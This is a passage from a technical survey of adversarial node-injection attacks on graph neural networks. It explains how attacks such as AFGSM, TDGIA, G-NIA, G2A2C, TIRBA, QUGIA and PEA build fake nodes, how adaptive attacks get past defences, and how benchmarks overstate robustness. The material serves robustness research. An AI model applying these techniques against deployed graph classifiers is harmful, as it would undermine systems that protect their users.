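An attack's score gives the most weight to the defences that withstand it best, whereas a defence's score gives the most weight to its lowest accuracies. In the injection tests, a defence's score combines six accuracy values, including the accuracy without any attack. The lowest value has a weight of 67% and the next lowest 17%.

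Suppose a defence has accuracies of 80% without an attack and 78%, 76%, 74%, 70% and 40% under the five attacks. The average of all six accuracies is about 70%, the average of the three worst is 61%, and the weighted score is 51%. An attacker who can choose the method would use the one that reduces accuracy to 40%, so even the weighted score overstates the robustness of a defence with one serious weakness.

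This design rewards methods that work against many different opponents, as Zheng and colleagues intended, but not defences that withstand an attacker who has studied them. Zheng and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Yet, as Mujkanovic and colleagues note, the benchmark uses only transfer attacks, which the attacker designs on a surrogate model. Ngo and colleagues add that it leaves out poisoning, attacks on chosen targets, and any comparison between graphs with high and low homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to be alike.

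The benchmark seems to be dormant. Its makers promised continuously updated leaderboards, but when last checked in December 2024, a catalogue entry for the code, THUDM's *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021), showed no changes after November 2023. THUDM is the account where the Tsinghua University group publishes its software. The installable package, THUDM's *GRB*, is still at version 0.1.0 and requires an old version of PyTorch, the library it runs on. Researchers can still use the graphs and rules, but a good score shows resistance only to attacks from 2021 or earlier.

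### Baselines, queries and the strongest attack

A study should report how much random fake nodes lower accuracy at the same budget as the attack, because they might do nearly as much damage as designed ones. In the 2018 experiments on Cora, designed fake nodes did far more damage than random ones, which is strong evidence that the design mattered.

An attack's margin over a simple baseline can depend on the model attacked. Ngo and colleagues built a baseline that chooses edges by the links and features of the nodes at their ends, without gradients or a surrogate model. With one edge change per target on Citeseer, it made an undefended GCN misclassify 15.2% of targets, while the best established attack reached 34.5%. Against GNNGuard, a defence that reduces the influence of dissimilar neighbours, the baseline and the best established attack both reached 4.7%. GNNGuard may be hard to beat,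 or these attacks may be the wrong ones to test it with because they were designed on other models.

An attack that tries many candidates should be compared with a random baseline that tries as many. If a random injection has a 1% chance of flipping a target, the best of 100 independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Comparing an attack that used 100 queries with a single random injection would therefore mix the effect of the method with the effect of the extra attempts. Foth and colleagues compare their attack with both a single random change and a random search that uses as many model evaluations. In their tests on Reddit discussion threads, where the attacker changed edges, random search never worked well, so their attack's advantage there didn't come from the number of attempts.

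A single random change can also show that a dataset is fragile. Foth and colleagues used artificial graphs in which the model must sort nodes into six clusters, given only one labelled node per cluster. Random edge changes damaged the predictions considerably because they depend entirely on those few labelled nodes. A large drop on such data is therefore weaker evidence about the model than the same drop on other data.

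Testing a model with several attacks is better than using one, because the attack that should be strongest sometimes isn't. On the Reddit threads, an attack designed for SAN, one of the graph transformers that Foth and colleagues tested, did less damage than changes designed on a GCN and transferred to SAN. Reporting only the attack designed for SAN would have made the model look more robust than it was, so they give the result of the strongest of nine attacks at each budget. They used only 50 graphs per dataset, though, so one changed prediction moves accuracy by two percentage points in a single run.

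### Why measured robustness is only an upper bound

A model's true robust accuracy at budget $b$ is its accuracy under the worst attack that the budget allows. If $\Phi_b(G)$ is the set of all graphs the attacker could produce from $G$, then

$$\min_{G' \in \Phi_b(G)} \mathrm{acc}(f, G') \;\le\; \mathrm{acc}(f, G'_{\text{found}}),$$

where $G'_{\text{found}}$ is the most damaging graph that the researchers found. They can almost never search the whole set, so the number they report is an upper bound. A better attack can lower it, while a weak one leaves it too high. A certified guarantee approaches the true value from below.

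Researchers should test a defence against adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of how the defence works. Many defences look for a property that separates fake edges from genuine ones, such as connecting nodes with very different features, and researchers often identify that property by studying a single attack. An attacker who knows the rule can avoid edges that break it, so a defence that stops the original attack may not make the model any harder to fool.

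Mujkanovic and colleagues tested how much adaptive attacks matter for edge changes. They sorted 49 published defences into categories, chose seven to cover the range before running any experiments, and designed attacks for each. They also tuned the defences to be more robust than with their original settings. On average, the adaptive attacks reduced the area measure of robustness by 40% compared with attacks transferred from a GCN. This is a relative reduction in area, not a loss of 40 percentage points of accuracy. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN under attacks on the whole graph, and most of the others offered little improvement.

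Mujkanovic and colleagues built such an attack against SVD-GCN, a defence that replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified version that keeps only its main patterns. This filters out the edges that ordinary attacks add. It also makes gradients unstable, so an attacker can't easily tell which edges would help. While searching for edges, they replaced the simplification with a smoother approximation that favours edges in line with the main patterns, since these survive the filter. They then tested the edges on the real defence. On Cora ML, a version of the citation network, accuracy fell below 24% with changes equal to 2% of the edges. The first working version of the attack took about three days to develop, compared with half an hour for an attack on Jaccard-GCN, a simpler defence that removes edges between dissimilar nodes.

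The main objection to adaptive attacks is that real attackers rarely know as much as these attacks assume. Ngo and colleagues leave fully adaptive attacks out of their benchmark for this reason, and Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that transfer attacks are relevant to security. Transfer attacks can show how a model fares against an attacker with limited knowledge, but they can't support a claim of general robustness, because another attacker may know more or guess better.

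Ngo and colleagues also ran one standard attack, PR-BCD, directly against the defended models and found only marginal differences from the version that used a surrogate. This probably doesn't conflict with the 40% figure, although it seems to. Giving a standard attack access to the defended model is much less work than designing an attack to get past its defence, and Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that the easier approach may produce a weak attack.

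The 40% figure doesn't carry over directly to node injection, because deleting edges was especially effective against three of the seven defences, including GNNGuard, and an injection attacker can't delete anything. The upper-bound argument still applies, since it holds for any set of permitted changes. Foth and colleagues provide some direct evidence from accounts injected into retweet trees. On the celebrity-news trees, attacks adapted to each graph transformer were significantly stronger than the baselines in most cases, although an attack designed for a different transformer sometimes did the most damage.

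## How does an attacker with gradients build the injected nodes?

A gradient gives the rate at which a model's output changes as each of its inputs changes. An attacker can calculate it on the victim model if they know its parameters, or on a surrogate model if they don't. This approach suits features that can take any value in a range, because the attacker can move each value slightly in the direction that does the most harm, recalculate the gradient and repeat. Links can't be adjusted in small steps like this because a link either exists or doesn't.

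### Two choices that depend on each other

The worked example with four genuine neighbours shows what goes wrong. Suppose the injected node's number is −2, and treat its link to the target as a quantity $e$ that can take any value from 0 (no link) to 1 (a full link). Without the link, the target's score is 0.77. The gradient at $e=0$ is −0.99, so a straight-line extrapolation to $e=1$ predicts a score of −0.23 and a change of class. The actual link leaves the score at 0.11, and the prediction stays the same. The extrapolation fails because the weight on the injected node's message is

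$$\frac{e}{\sqrt{(5+e)(1+e)}},$$

which grows more and more slowly as the link raises both nodes' degrees.

An attacker could optimise fractional links and round them to 0 or 1 at the end. But if the best fractional solution spreads the budget over fifty links of 0.02 each, rounding removes all of them.

The attacker also has to choose links and features that work together. In a one-layer GCN, the injected node's contribution is its link weight multiplied by its features. Without a link, the gradient for the features is zero, so the attacker can't use it to choose them. If the features are zero instead, the gradient for the link reflects only the slight weakening of the genuine neighbours' messages. The attacker therefore has to settle one choice, at least provisionally, before the gradient for the other is of much use. AFGSM, TDGIA and G-NIA each do this differently.

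### AFGSM: a formula for features and links

Wang and colleagues designed AFGSM to change the prediction for one target node, $v_0$. Its surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the non-linear step between the layers, so the class scores are $Z=\hat{A}^2XW$. The attack minimises the margin between the target's true class $c$ and the strongest rival,

$$L = Z_{v_0,c}-\max_{c'\neq c} Z_{v_0,c'},$$

which becomes negative when the surrogate misclassifies the target.

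The method injects nodes one at a time and fixes each node's number of links in advance. It also ignores the small rise in the degrees of the genuine nodes that receive those links. In the worked example, this approximation would shift the break-even point only slightly, from −2.37 to −2.42.

With these simplifications, the margin is a linear function of the injected features, which are all 0 or 1 in this method. The best choice is therefore to switch on every feature that lowers the margin and leave the rest off. In a citation network, these features are the words that count more towards the rival class than towards the true one. The list depends only on the surrogate's weights, not on the links, so AFGSM computes it once. It then gives each fake paper as many words from the list as an average real paper contains in total, and allows two words together only if some real paper contains both.

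For the links, AFGSM calculates a gradient for every genuine node $u$ and chooses the nodes with the lowest values. Let $s(x)$ measure how strongly features $x$ favour the true class over the rival, and let $b$ equal 1 if the injected node links directly to the target and 0 otherwise. Up to a positive factor, the gradient is

$$g_u = \frac{b\,s(x_u)}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_{\text{inj}}\,\tilde{d}_u}}+\frac{A_{uv_0}\,s(x_{\text{inj}})}{\tilde{d}_u}.$$

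The first term treats the injected node as a bridge that carries the features of $u$ to the target. This term favours genuine nodes that resemble the rival class. The second term applies when $u$ is already a neighbour of the target, so the injected features can also reach the target through $u$. This route is strongest when $u$ has few links.

The attacker needs the graph and enough labels to train the surrogate. Wang and colleagues retrained the victim on the altered graph, but gave the injected nodes no labels. With ten injected nodes and 20 links per target on Citeseer, a GCN's accuracy on 50 targets fell from 89.2% to 22.4%, compared with 77.2% for random fake nodes. Retraining the surrogate after each injection lowered accuracy to 10.4%. An adapted version of Meta-attack, which calculates gradients through the whole training process, matched that result but took up to 3,000 times as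 long as AFGSM. The budget is large for Citeseer, because an average node has between three and four links and the attacker could give a target ten fake neighbours.

AFGSM is fast enough to attack larger graphs. On a sample of about 149,000 Reddit posts, where the attack could choose only links, it lowered a GCN's accuracy from 86.0% to 57.2%, while random injection had no effect on average. *HeTa* (2025) reuses AFGSM's derivation, applying the same linear approximation to graphs with several kinds of relation, and attacks the relation with the largest weight in its surrogate.

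### TDGIA: links first, then features

Zou and colleagues wanted to lower accuracy on many targets at once, so TDGIA looks for genuine nodes whose neighbourhoods protect them least. It scores each target node $v$ by

$$\lambda_v=\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{d_v\,\tau}}+\frac{0.1}{d_v},$$

where $d_v$ is the target's number of links and $\tau$ is the maximum number per injected node. The first term follows the weight that a GCN would give the injected node's message, and the second follows the weight in networks that average over neighbours.

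The method then multiplies $\lambda_v$ by $0.67+0.33\,p_v$, where $p_v$ is the probability the surrogate gives to the target's presumed class. The attacker doesn't know the true classes of the test nodes, so TDGIA uses the surrogate's original predictions instead. The number of links affects the score more than the surrogate's confidence does. With $\tau=100$, a node with four links has a $\lambda_v$ of 0.070 and a node with twenty has 0.025. Even if $p_v$ is zero for the first node, its final score is 0.047, so it still ranks above the second.

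TDGIA injects a fifth of its nodes at a time. It links them to the highest-scoring targets, optimises their features on the surrogate for 2,000 steps, and moves on to the next batch. The features minimise

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{v\in T}\max(4+\ln p_v,\,0)^2.$$

This loss addresses a weakness of cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which an attacker can reverse by minimising $\ln p_v$. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes down the score of a target's presumed class. Only comparisons within a column matter.

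| Probability of the presumed class | Reversed cross-entropy | TDGIA's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 3.31 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

Reversed cross-entropy pushes hardest on the target whose correct class has a probability of 2%, though the surrogate already misclassifies it. TDGIA's loss concentrates on the uncertain target and stops pushing once that probability falls below about 1.8%. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) found that attacks sharing one budget across many nodes also waste effort on misclassified ones. It argues that a loss should push only on correctly classified nodes and favour those close to the boundary between classes. TDGIA, however, keeps pushing some way past the boundary, which may help when the victim model's boundary is slightly different from the surrogate's.

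TDGIA also keeps features within a permitted range by passing them through a sine function. Clipping them instead would leave any value that passed a limit stuck there, because the gradient beyond the limit is zero.

Zou and colleagues tested TDGIA as an evasion attack with no access to the victim models. The surrogate was a GCN with layer normalisation, which rescales each node's representation. On the KDD Cup graph, TDGIA injected 500 nodes with up to 88 links each, or fewer than one link for each of the 50,000 targets. It lowered the weighted average accuracy of the twelve best contest defences by 8.1 points, from 68.6% to 60.5%. The best contest attack lowered it by 3.7 points, and an adapted version of AFGSM by 3.8.

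Most of TDGIA's advantage came from its choice of links, which almost doubled the drop. Adding the smoothed optimisation to AFGSM raised the drop only from 3.8 to 4.1 points. The defences also mattered a lot. Zou and colleagues note that most of the top attacks could cut a plain GCN's accuracy from 68.4% to below 35%, so success against an undefended GCN is weak evidence that an attack will work on better-protected models.

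### G-NIA: a generator that learns to attack

Tao and colleagues optimised one attack separately for each target, which took 1.17 seconds per node. They also built G-NIA (Generalizable Node Injection Attack), a neural network that learns from many targets and then produces an injected node for a new target in about 2.5 milliseconds, not counting training.

G-NIA first generates the injected node's features from the surrogate's representation of the target and the surrogate's weights for the true class and the most likely wrong class. If the features are continuous, a function keeps them within the range of the real data. A second part of the network then scores possible links to the target or its direct neighbours. It uses the generated features as one of its inputs, so the choice of links can depend on them.

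To choose links while still having a usable gradient, G-NIA uses a technique called Gumbel-Top-k. It turns the link scores $z_i$ into shares that add up to 1,

$$\pi_i=\frac{\exp\big((z_i+\epsilon G_i)/t\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((z_j+\epsilon G_j)/t\big)}.$$

The random numbers $G_i$ make the generator try different links during training, and $\epsilon$ controls how much. Lowering the temperature $t$ brings the result closer to a single choice. Without the random part, scores of 2, 1.5 and 0 give shares of 57%, 35% and 8% at a temperature of 1, but the first link gets over 99% at a temperature of 0.1. The shares still vary smoothly with the scores, so training can adjust the scores by gradient. To choose more than one link, the method repeats the selection and leaves out the links it has already chosen. After training, it picks whole links rather than fractional shares.

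The objective is the margin between the scores of the true class and the highest-scoring other class, as in AFGSM, summed over the targets. Training changes the generator's weights to reduce this sum. In the main tests, Tao and colleagues trained the generator against the model it would attack, and they also tested it with a surrogate model.

In one test on a sample of 10,004 Reddit posts, each attack could inject a single node with at most 11 links to make a GCN misclassify three nearby posts. G-NIA raised the misclassification rate from 3.9% to 92.6%, while AFGSM raised it to 51.9%. This comparison favours G-NIA, since AFGSM can produce only features of 0 or 1 and Reddit's features are continuous. On Citeseer, which has binary features, the two methods reached 63.5% and 63.2%.

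Tao and colleagues also measured how much it matters to coordinate links and features. On Reddit, with one node and one link per target, the full G-NIA generator made a GCN misclassify 99.9% of targets. When the part that chooses links received zeros in place of the injected features, the rate fell to 62%. Using random links cut the attack's effect by about half, and using random features reduced it even more.

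### Margins and varied starting points

A margin loss can lead to a different attack from reversed cross-entropy. Suppose a surrogate model assigns a target node to class A, and the attacker can change the probabilities of classes A, B and C to either 44%, 28% and 28% or 46%, 47% and 7%. An attacker using reversed cross-entropy would choose the first option because A's probability is lower, although the model still predicts A. With a margin loss, the attacker would choose the second, which changes the prediction to B.

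In *Stronger and Transferable Node Injection Attacks*, Jain and Dutta (2024) compared a margin loss with cross-entropy. Their baseline is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps on the cross-entropy loss and keeps the features within limits. Switching to the margin loss improved the attack by only about half a point against a GCN on Cora. They suggest this is because the margin loss follows whichever rival class looks easiest to reach from the random starting features, when another class might be easier to reach from different features.

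They therefore add a second loss term for roughly the first two-thirds of the attack. It penalises cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point in the same direction) between the surrogate's outputs with the starting features and with the current ones. This pushes the search away from its starting point before the attack continues with the margin loss alone.

The next table gives the accuracy of a separately trained victim model on Cora after each attack, which was designed on a GCN. Each attack could add up to 200 nodes and 500 links, about 7% of the graph's nodes and 9% of its edges.

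| Attack | GCN victim | GAT victim |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy | 33.2% | 36.4% |
| Margin loss | 32.7% | 35.4% |
| Margin loss with varied directions | 21.0% | 22.9% |
| The same, with altered surrogate weights | 20.4% | 22.0% |
| Full method (R-NIA) | 17.0% | 18.4% |

Varying the search direction made by far the largest difference, lowering accuracy by about 12 points on both victim models. The penalty didn't work on its own. When PGD only minimised cosine similarity, the GCN was still 52.1% accurate, because moving away from the starting point doesn't necessarily lead towards a wrong class.

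The full method also keeps the relative sizes of the gradients when it updates the features, so different features can change by different amounts. Ordinary PGD uses only the sign of each gradient and changes every feature by the same amount. Keeping the relative sizes was enough on its own to lower PGD's result on the GCN from 33.2% to 26.1%. Much of R-NIA's strength thus comes from how it searches, and fairly little from the margin loss.

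Jain and Dutta say diversity makes the attack stronger, and they use a separate step to improve transfer. Before designing the attack, they shift the surrogate's weights slightly in the direction that raises its training loss, so that the injected features depend less on one trained model. Against a GAT victim, this step improved the attack by about one point on Cora and two on Citeseer.

The varied directions nevertheless helped more against unseen victim models than the step designed for transfer. A plausible reason is that a wider search finds features that make the wrong class win by a larger margin on the surrogate, and a larger margin is more likely to survive on a model with a different decision boundary. The experiments fit this explanation but don't separate it from the general increase in attack strength.

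### When the surrogate is a GCN

Wang and colleagues designed all of AFGSM's attacks on a GCN, including the ones they tested on GAT. A lower success rate on GAT could therefore mean that GAT is harder to fool, or only that the attack fits GCN better. With ten injected nodes and 20 links per target, they found these accuracies before and after the attack:

| Data | GCN | GAT |
|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 89.2% → 22.4% | 80.4% → 19.2% |
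| Cora | 92.8% → 30.4% | 78.8% → 40.4% |
| PubMed | 90.4% → 15.6% | 84.8% → 22.4% |
| DBLP, a citation network | 88.0% → 25.2% | 80.8% → 52.8% |

GAT appears much more robust on DBLP, but how much more depends on the attack. Wang and colleagues also tested FGSM, which uses the gradient that AFGSM approximates, and an injection version of Nettack. All three attacks left the GCN with between 25% and 27% accuracy, but GAT's accuracy was 64.4% after FGSM, 52.8% after AFGSM and 42.0% after Nettack. An attack designed using GAT might have done more damage than any of these.

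The type of features seems to matter too. Tao and colleagues trained G-NIA on a GCN and used it to attack GAT with one injected node and one link. The attack raised the share of targets GAT misclassified from 8.5% to 94.6% on Reddit, but only from 21.1% to 36.5% on Citeseer, which has binary features.

*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) offers a possible explanation, although it studies changes to node features rather than injection. Its attack depends partly on node degrees, which are the same for every model, and partly on the GCN's learned weights. Different architectures learn similar weights when features are continuous. On Cora ML, the attack lowered the accuracy of GAT and three other models by 56 to 58 points, about as much as on the GCN. The weights differ more when features are binary, and the attack kept only 21% to 69%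 of its effect when applied to other models.

Zou and colleagues compared seven surrogates for TDGIA and found that GCN produced the strongest attack, a drop of 8.1 points, while GraphSAGE produced the weakest, a drop of 4.9. They suggest that GCN works well because so many other models derive from it. GAT was not among the surrogates, and TDGIA scores links as if degrees determined the weight of a message, which is not true of GAT. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) included GAT in a broader comparison and found that attacks designed on it transferred better than those designed on other models. Transferred attacks were least effective against GAT and APPNP, a network that spreads predictions across many links.

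Jain and Dutta's results allow a more direct check, because they used both GCN and GAT as surrogates. When they designed R-NIA on a GCN, GAT kept 18.4% accuracy on Cora and a separately trained GCN kept 17.0%. When they designed the attack on another GAT instead, GAT kept 17.1%, which almost eliminated its small advantage over the GCN. For graph transformers, Foth and colleagues reduce the dependence on a GCN surrogate by replacing the models' discrete steps with continuous approximations, so an attack can use the transformer's own gradients.

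## How does an attacker without gradients build the injected nodes?

An attacker who has no gradients and doesn't want to rely on a surrogate has to learn from the victim model's outputs. The attacker can in principle estimate a gradient from class scores by slightly changing each feature of the injected node in turn, querying the model again and recording how far the target's score moves. On Cora, with 1,433 features per node, this takes 1,434 queries per gradient. Repeating it for the 2,000 steps that TDGIA takes would need almost 2.9 million queries for one injected node. The attacks in this section differ mainly in how they avoid most of those queries.

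How much an attacker learns from a query depends on what the model returns. Besides class scores or labels, some systems return embeddings, the nodes' representations before the model's final step. An attacker can learn how the model represents the entire graph from a single query for all the embeddings.

Some methods use most of the attacker's limited queries to train an attack that works on many targets. If training takes $Q$ queries and each of $m$ targets needs another $q$, the average is $Q/m + q$ queries per target. Long training can therefore make sense for an attacker with thousands of targets, but rarely for one with a single target.

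### Injection as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning treats the attack as a series of decisions. The state is the current graph, an action changes it, and a reward measures how much the change helped the attack. In NIPA, the 2019 poisoning attack by Sun and colleagues, the actions add links to a batch of fake nodes and choose their labels. Each reward takes a lot of computation because the attacker can measure an action's effect only after a model has trained on the altered graph.

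Ju, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Let Graph be the Go Board*, use the same idea for evasion, where the victim model stays fixed and the attacker can query it after every link. Their method, G2A2C (Gradient-free Graph Advantage Actor Critic), first generates the features of an injected node and then adds its links one at a time. It stops when the target's prediction changes or the budget runs out. The reward for a link is

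$$r_t = L(G'_{t+1}) - L(G'_t),$$

where $G'_t$ is the graph before the link and $G'_{t+1}$ the graph after it. $L$ is the cross-entropy loss on the target, measured against the model's original prediction, so the attacker doesn't need the true class. The rewards add up to the total rise in loss, and a changed prediction earns a bonus. Generating features earns no reward of its own, because a node without links changes nothing.

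In the worked example with four genuine neighbours, the target's score was 0.77 before the attack. If the model converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, the loss is 0.38. An injected node with the number −1 raises the loss to 0.52, so the reward is 0.14. A value of −3 raises the loss to 0.79 and changes the prediction, so the reward is 0.41 plus the bonus.

G2A2C learns from these rewards with two kinds of network. The actor chooses features and links, and the critic predicts the total reward $V(s_t)$ still to come from state $s_t$. Training minimises

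$$-\log p(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big(R_t - V(s_t)\big),$$

where $p(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the actor gave to its action and $R_t$ is the total reward that followed, with later rewards counting slightly less. If the critic expected 0.25 in the example, the first injected node did worse than expected and the second did better, so training makes the first less likely and the second more likely. The gradients in this step pass only through the attacker's own networks, and the victim supplies nothing but scores.

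With one injected node and one link per target, G2A2C raised a GCN's misclassification rate from 18.4% to 36.3% on Cora and from 8.5% to 98.7% on Reddit. TDGIA raised it to 29.5% and 91.8%. When Ju and colleagues applied NIPA to the same task, it reached only 12.5% on Reddit, but 44.2% when they gave its injected nodes features generated by G2A2C. NIPA was at a disadvantage because it was built for poisoning with many nodes, but the gap still suggests that an attack is much weaker when it chooses links without designing features.

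G2A2C benefited most from injecting more nodes and least from giving the same node extra links. With three injected nodes per target, the GCN's accuracy fell to around 10% on all the datasets. The weaker effect of extra links fits the GCN's weighting rule, under which each new link weakens the node's other links.

Ju and colleagues argue that querying the target model directly avoids the harm caused by a mismatched surrogate. Their results only partly support this. When they attacked GAT instead of a GCN, G2A2C's lead over G-NIA, which used a GCN surrogate, grew on Citeseer and PubMed. But its lead over TDGIA, which also used a surrogate, shrank on all three datasets tested, for example from 6.8 to 5.1 points on Cora. They don't report how many queries G2A2C needed for training.

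### TIRBA: sharing information between features and links

*Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* introduced TIRBA in July 2026. TIRBA keeps the actor and critic, but where G2A2C uses separate networks for features and links, TIRBA runs two networks side by side, combines their results after the first layer, and adds information about the target before the second layer. The choice of features can therefore reflect the surrounding links, and vice versa.

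TIRBA also starts its search from a more promising point. It averages the features of accessible nodes in the class that the victim model ranks second for the target, then adds this average, multiplied by a set strength, to the actor's proposed features. Its critic receives the difference between the target's representation and the average representation of the target's genuine neighbours, which makes a disturbance around the target easier to detect.

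The table gives misclassification rates with one injected node and one link per target. PGD is the gradient method from the previous section.

| Victim and data | No attack | Random node | PGD | G2A2C | TIRBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora | 19.8% | 23.7% | 48.0% | 33.1% | 63.8% |
| GCN, Citeseer | 31.6% | 37.0% | 58.6% | 53.7% | 74.0% |
| GCN, PubMed | 23.7% | 62.8% | 69.2% | 81.2% | 88.8% |
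| GAT, Cora | 21.0% | 22.0% | 44.8% | 26.5% | 51.1% |
| GAT, Citeseer | 31.3% | 35.0% | 51.2% | 55.5% | 64.1% |
| GAT, PubMed | 23.6% | 63.4% | 75.0% | 87.8% | 94.0% |

TIRBA did best in every row, but the high misclassification rates on PubMed are due in large part to the dataset. A random node already made the GCN misclassify 62.8% of targets there, so TIRBA's design added 26 points, compared with 40 on Cora.

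These results provide little evidence on whether coordinating features with link choices helps. TIRBA always links the injected node to the target first, so with a budget of one link it has no other links to choose, and the comparison tests only the features. Removing the class average weakened the attack more than removing any other single component, so much of the improvement seems to come from knowing what a rival class's features look like.

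TIRBA's features may also be less constrained than G2A2C's. Real features in Cora and Citeseer are 0 or 1, and G2A2C rounds its own to match. TIRBA's published formula produces values between 0 and 1 and has no rounding step. Fractional features, which no real paper in these datasets could have, could account for part of the gap.

### QUGIA: linking through the victim's neighbours

*Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces QUGIA, which works without a trained attacker. The goal is to lower accuracy across all test nodes, so each injected node is meant to affect several of them. QUGIA starts with the test nodes that have the most neighbours in the test set, whereas TDGIA gives priority to nodes with few links. It links each injected node to one of these victims and a random selection of the victim's test-set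 neighbours. It then searches for features that lower the margin between the true class and the strongest rival, summed over the group.

QUGIA builds the injected node by copying the victim and changing a fixed number of the copy's features. It sets each of these features to the lowest or highest value in the data, whichever is further from the original value. The attack then only has to choose which features to change, but there are about $10^{25}$ ways to choose ten of Cora's 1,433 features.

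QUGIA narrows the search by keeping a probability for every feature and making a Bayesian-style update after each result. Each new candidate keeps some of the previous feature changes and replaces the rest. If ten features may change and the exploration rate is 30%, QUGIA draws three new features and keeps seven. The rate falls over time, so early candidates vary widely and later ones refine what has worked. QUGIA accepts a candidate only if it lowers the loss. The published update rule appears to contain a sign error, because it gives a feature more weight when adding it fails to lower the loss.

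Liu and colleagues report accuracy averaged over GCN, GAT and APPNP. With injected nodes equal to 5% of the graph, QUGIA reduced the score on Cora to 0.815, while the best surrogate-based attack, a variant of TDGIA, reduced it to 0.898. On a large citation network from arXiv, the corresponding scores were 0.778 and 0.881. The surrogates had the same architecture as the victim, which should have favoured the attacks that used them. Weak attacks leave scores as high as 0.99, well above normal accuracy on Cora, so the scores are probably relative to the clean model's accuracy.

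G2A2C did much worse in Liu and colleagues' tests than in its original paper. They gave it the same maximum number of queries per node as QUGIA. The score on Cora was 0.953 after G2A2C's attack and 0.899 after TDGIA's, where a lower score means a stronger attack. The query limit may explain part of G2A2C's weak result, but Liu and colleagues attribute the result to its focus on single targets, which makes it poor at dividing a budget across a whole test set.

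### Attacking with labels alone

An attacker who sees only predicted labels can still measure how close a prediction is to changing by querying the model repeatedly. Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2022) used this approach against graph classifiers in a student project, *Hard Label Black Box Node Injection Attack on Graph Neural Network*. They adapted an attack that changes existing edges so that it changes only the links of injected nodes.

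The attack gives every possible link of the injected nodes a number and switches a link on or off if its number reaches 0.5. It multiplies all the numbers by a common factor and looks for the smallest factor that changes the predicted class. If the class changes at a factor of 4 but not at 2, the next query tries 3, and so on. The result is a distance, which varies much more smoothly than the predicted class. The attacker can estimate a gradient by comparing distances for slightly different sets of numbers, and each comparison takes several queries.

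The victim was GIN (Graph Isomorphism Network), a message-passing network that adds up neighbours' messages without dividing by degree. On COIL-DEL, a dataset of graphs representing 100 kinds of object, the attack succeeded on 51.6% of graphs with a budget of 10% extra nodes and about 544 queries. With 20% extra nodes and about 823 queries, it succeeded on 71.5%. These graphs have around 20 nodes each, so the smaller budget is about two injected nodes.

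One version of the attack began by linking the injected nodes to the graph's best-connected node. This step alone, before any search, accounted for 51 of 145 successes on COIL-DEL and 14 of 21 on a set of film-actor networks. For chemical compounds with about 30 atoms, the search flipped an average of 128 links at the 10% budget, although three injected nodes could have only about 90 links to a compound of that size. A few large compounds may have raised the average, but the attack seems to have linked the fake atoms to most of the graph in many cases.

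### PEANUT: one query and an eigenvector

*PEANUT* (March 2026) describes an attack called PEA (Perturbation by Eigenvector Alignment), which needs one query and no search. The attacker asks for the model's output on every node of the clean graph, calculates link weights from those outputs, and adds the nodes. The outputs are class scores for node classification and the embeddings before pooling for graph-level tasks. Few public services would reveal those embeddings.

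By default, the injected nodes have features of zero, so they have no message of their own. They do harm as relays, by collecting messages from genuine nodes and sending the mixture back. The derivation uses SGC, a GCN without the non-linear steps. Let $H=XW$ hold the class scores that each genuine node's own features would give, and let $b$ list the link weights of one injected node. In the first layer, the injected node collects $b^{\top}H$. In the second, it returns this mixture to each genuine node in proportion to their link. The outputs therefore change by

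$$\Delta Z = b\,b^{\top}H, \qquad \|\Delta Z\|^2 = \|b\|^2\; b^{\top}\big(HH^{\top}\big)\,b.$$

The budget fixes the length of $b$ at $\Delta$, so the attacker can only choose its direction. An eigenvector of $HH^{\top}$ is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. If $b$ contains an amount $c_k$ of each unit eigenvector $u_k$, then

$$b^{\top}\big(HH^{\top}\big)\,b=\sum_k \lambda_k c_k^2, \qquad \sum_k c_k^2=\Delta^2.$$

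The sum is largest when $b$ lies along $u_1$, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The messages then reinforce each other at the injected node, and the nodes that contributed most receive the most back.

For example, suppose that two nodes' own features give scores of 3 and 4, where positive scores mean class A. The eigenvector is (0.6, 0.8). With these link weights and a budget of 1, the injected node collects 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 and returns 3 to one node and 4 to the other, a change of size 5. The eigenvector is the best choice, but equal links of 0.71 do almost as well, returning 3.5 to each node for a change of size 4.95.

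The example also shows a weakness of PEA, which moves the outputs as far as possible without controlling the direction. Both nodes move further into class A, so neither prediction changes. PEA can still do great damage in a graph with several classes, because every genuine node receives the same mixture, scaled by its link weight. If the mixture favours one class strongly enough, nodes from all the other classes move towards it.

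An outside attacker doesn't know $H$, so PEA uses the model's actual outputs instead. *PEANUT* supports this with an inequality that doesn't prove the substitute works, but in its tests the substitute changed the outputs about as much as the true $H$ did. PEA also has to remove negative link weights, because a simple input check would block them. It flips the eigenvector's sign if that makes more weights positive, then sets any remaining negative weights to zero.

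### Which architectures does PEA damage?

These are the accuracy losses, in percentage points, when the attacker injects 5% extra nodes with zero features. The random attack chooses link weights at random under the same budget.

| Victim | Cora, PEA | Cora, random | Citeseer, PEA | Citeseer, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGC | 41.6 | 33.3 | 8.9 | 6.4 |
| GCN | 39.0 | 30.8 | 10.1 | 7.9 |
| GIN | 50.3 | 49.1 | 44.5 | 45.3 |
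| GraphSAGE | 3.1 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

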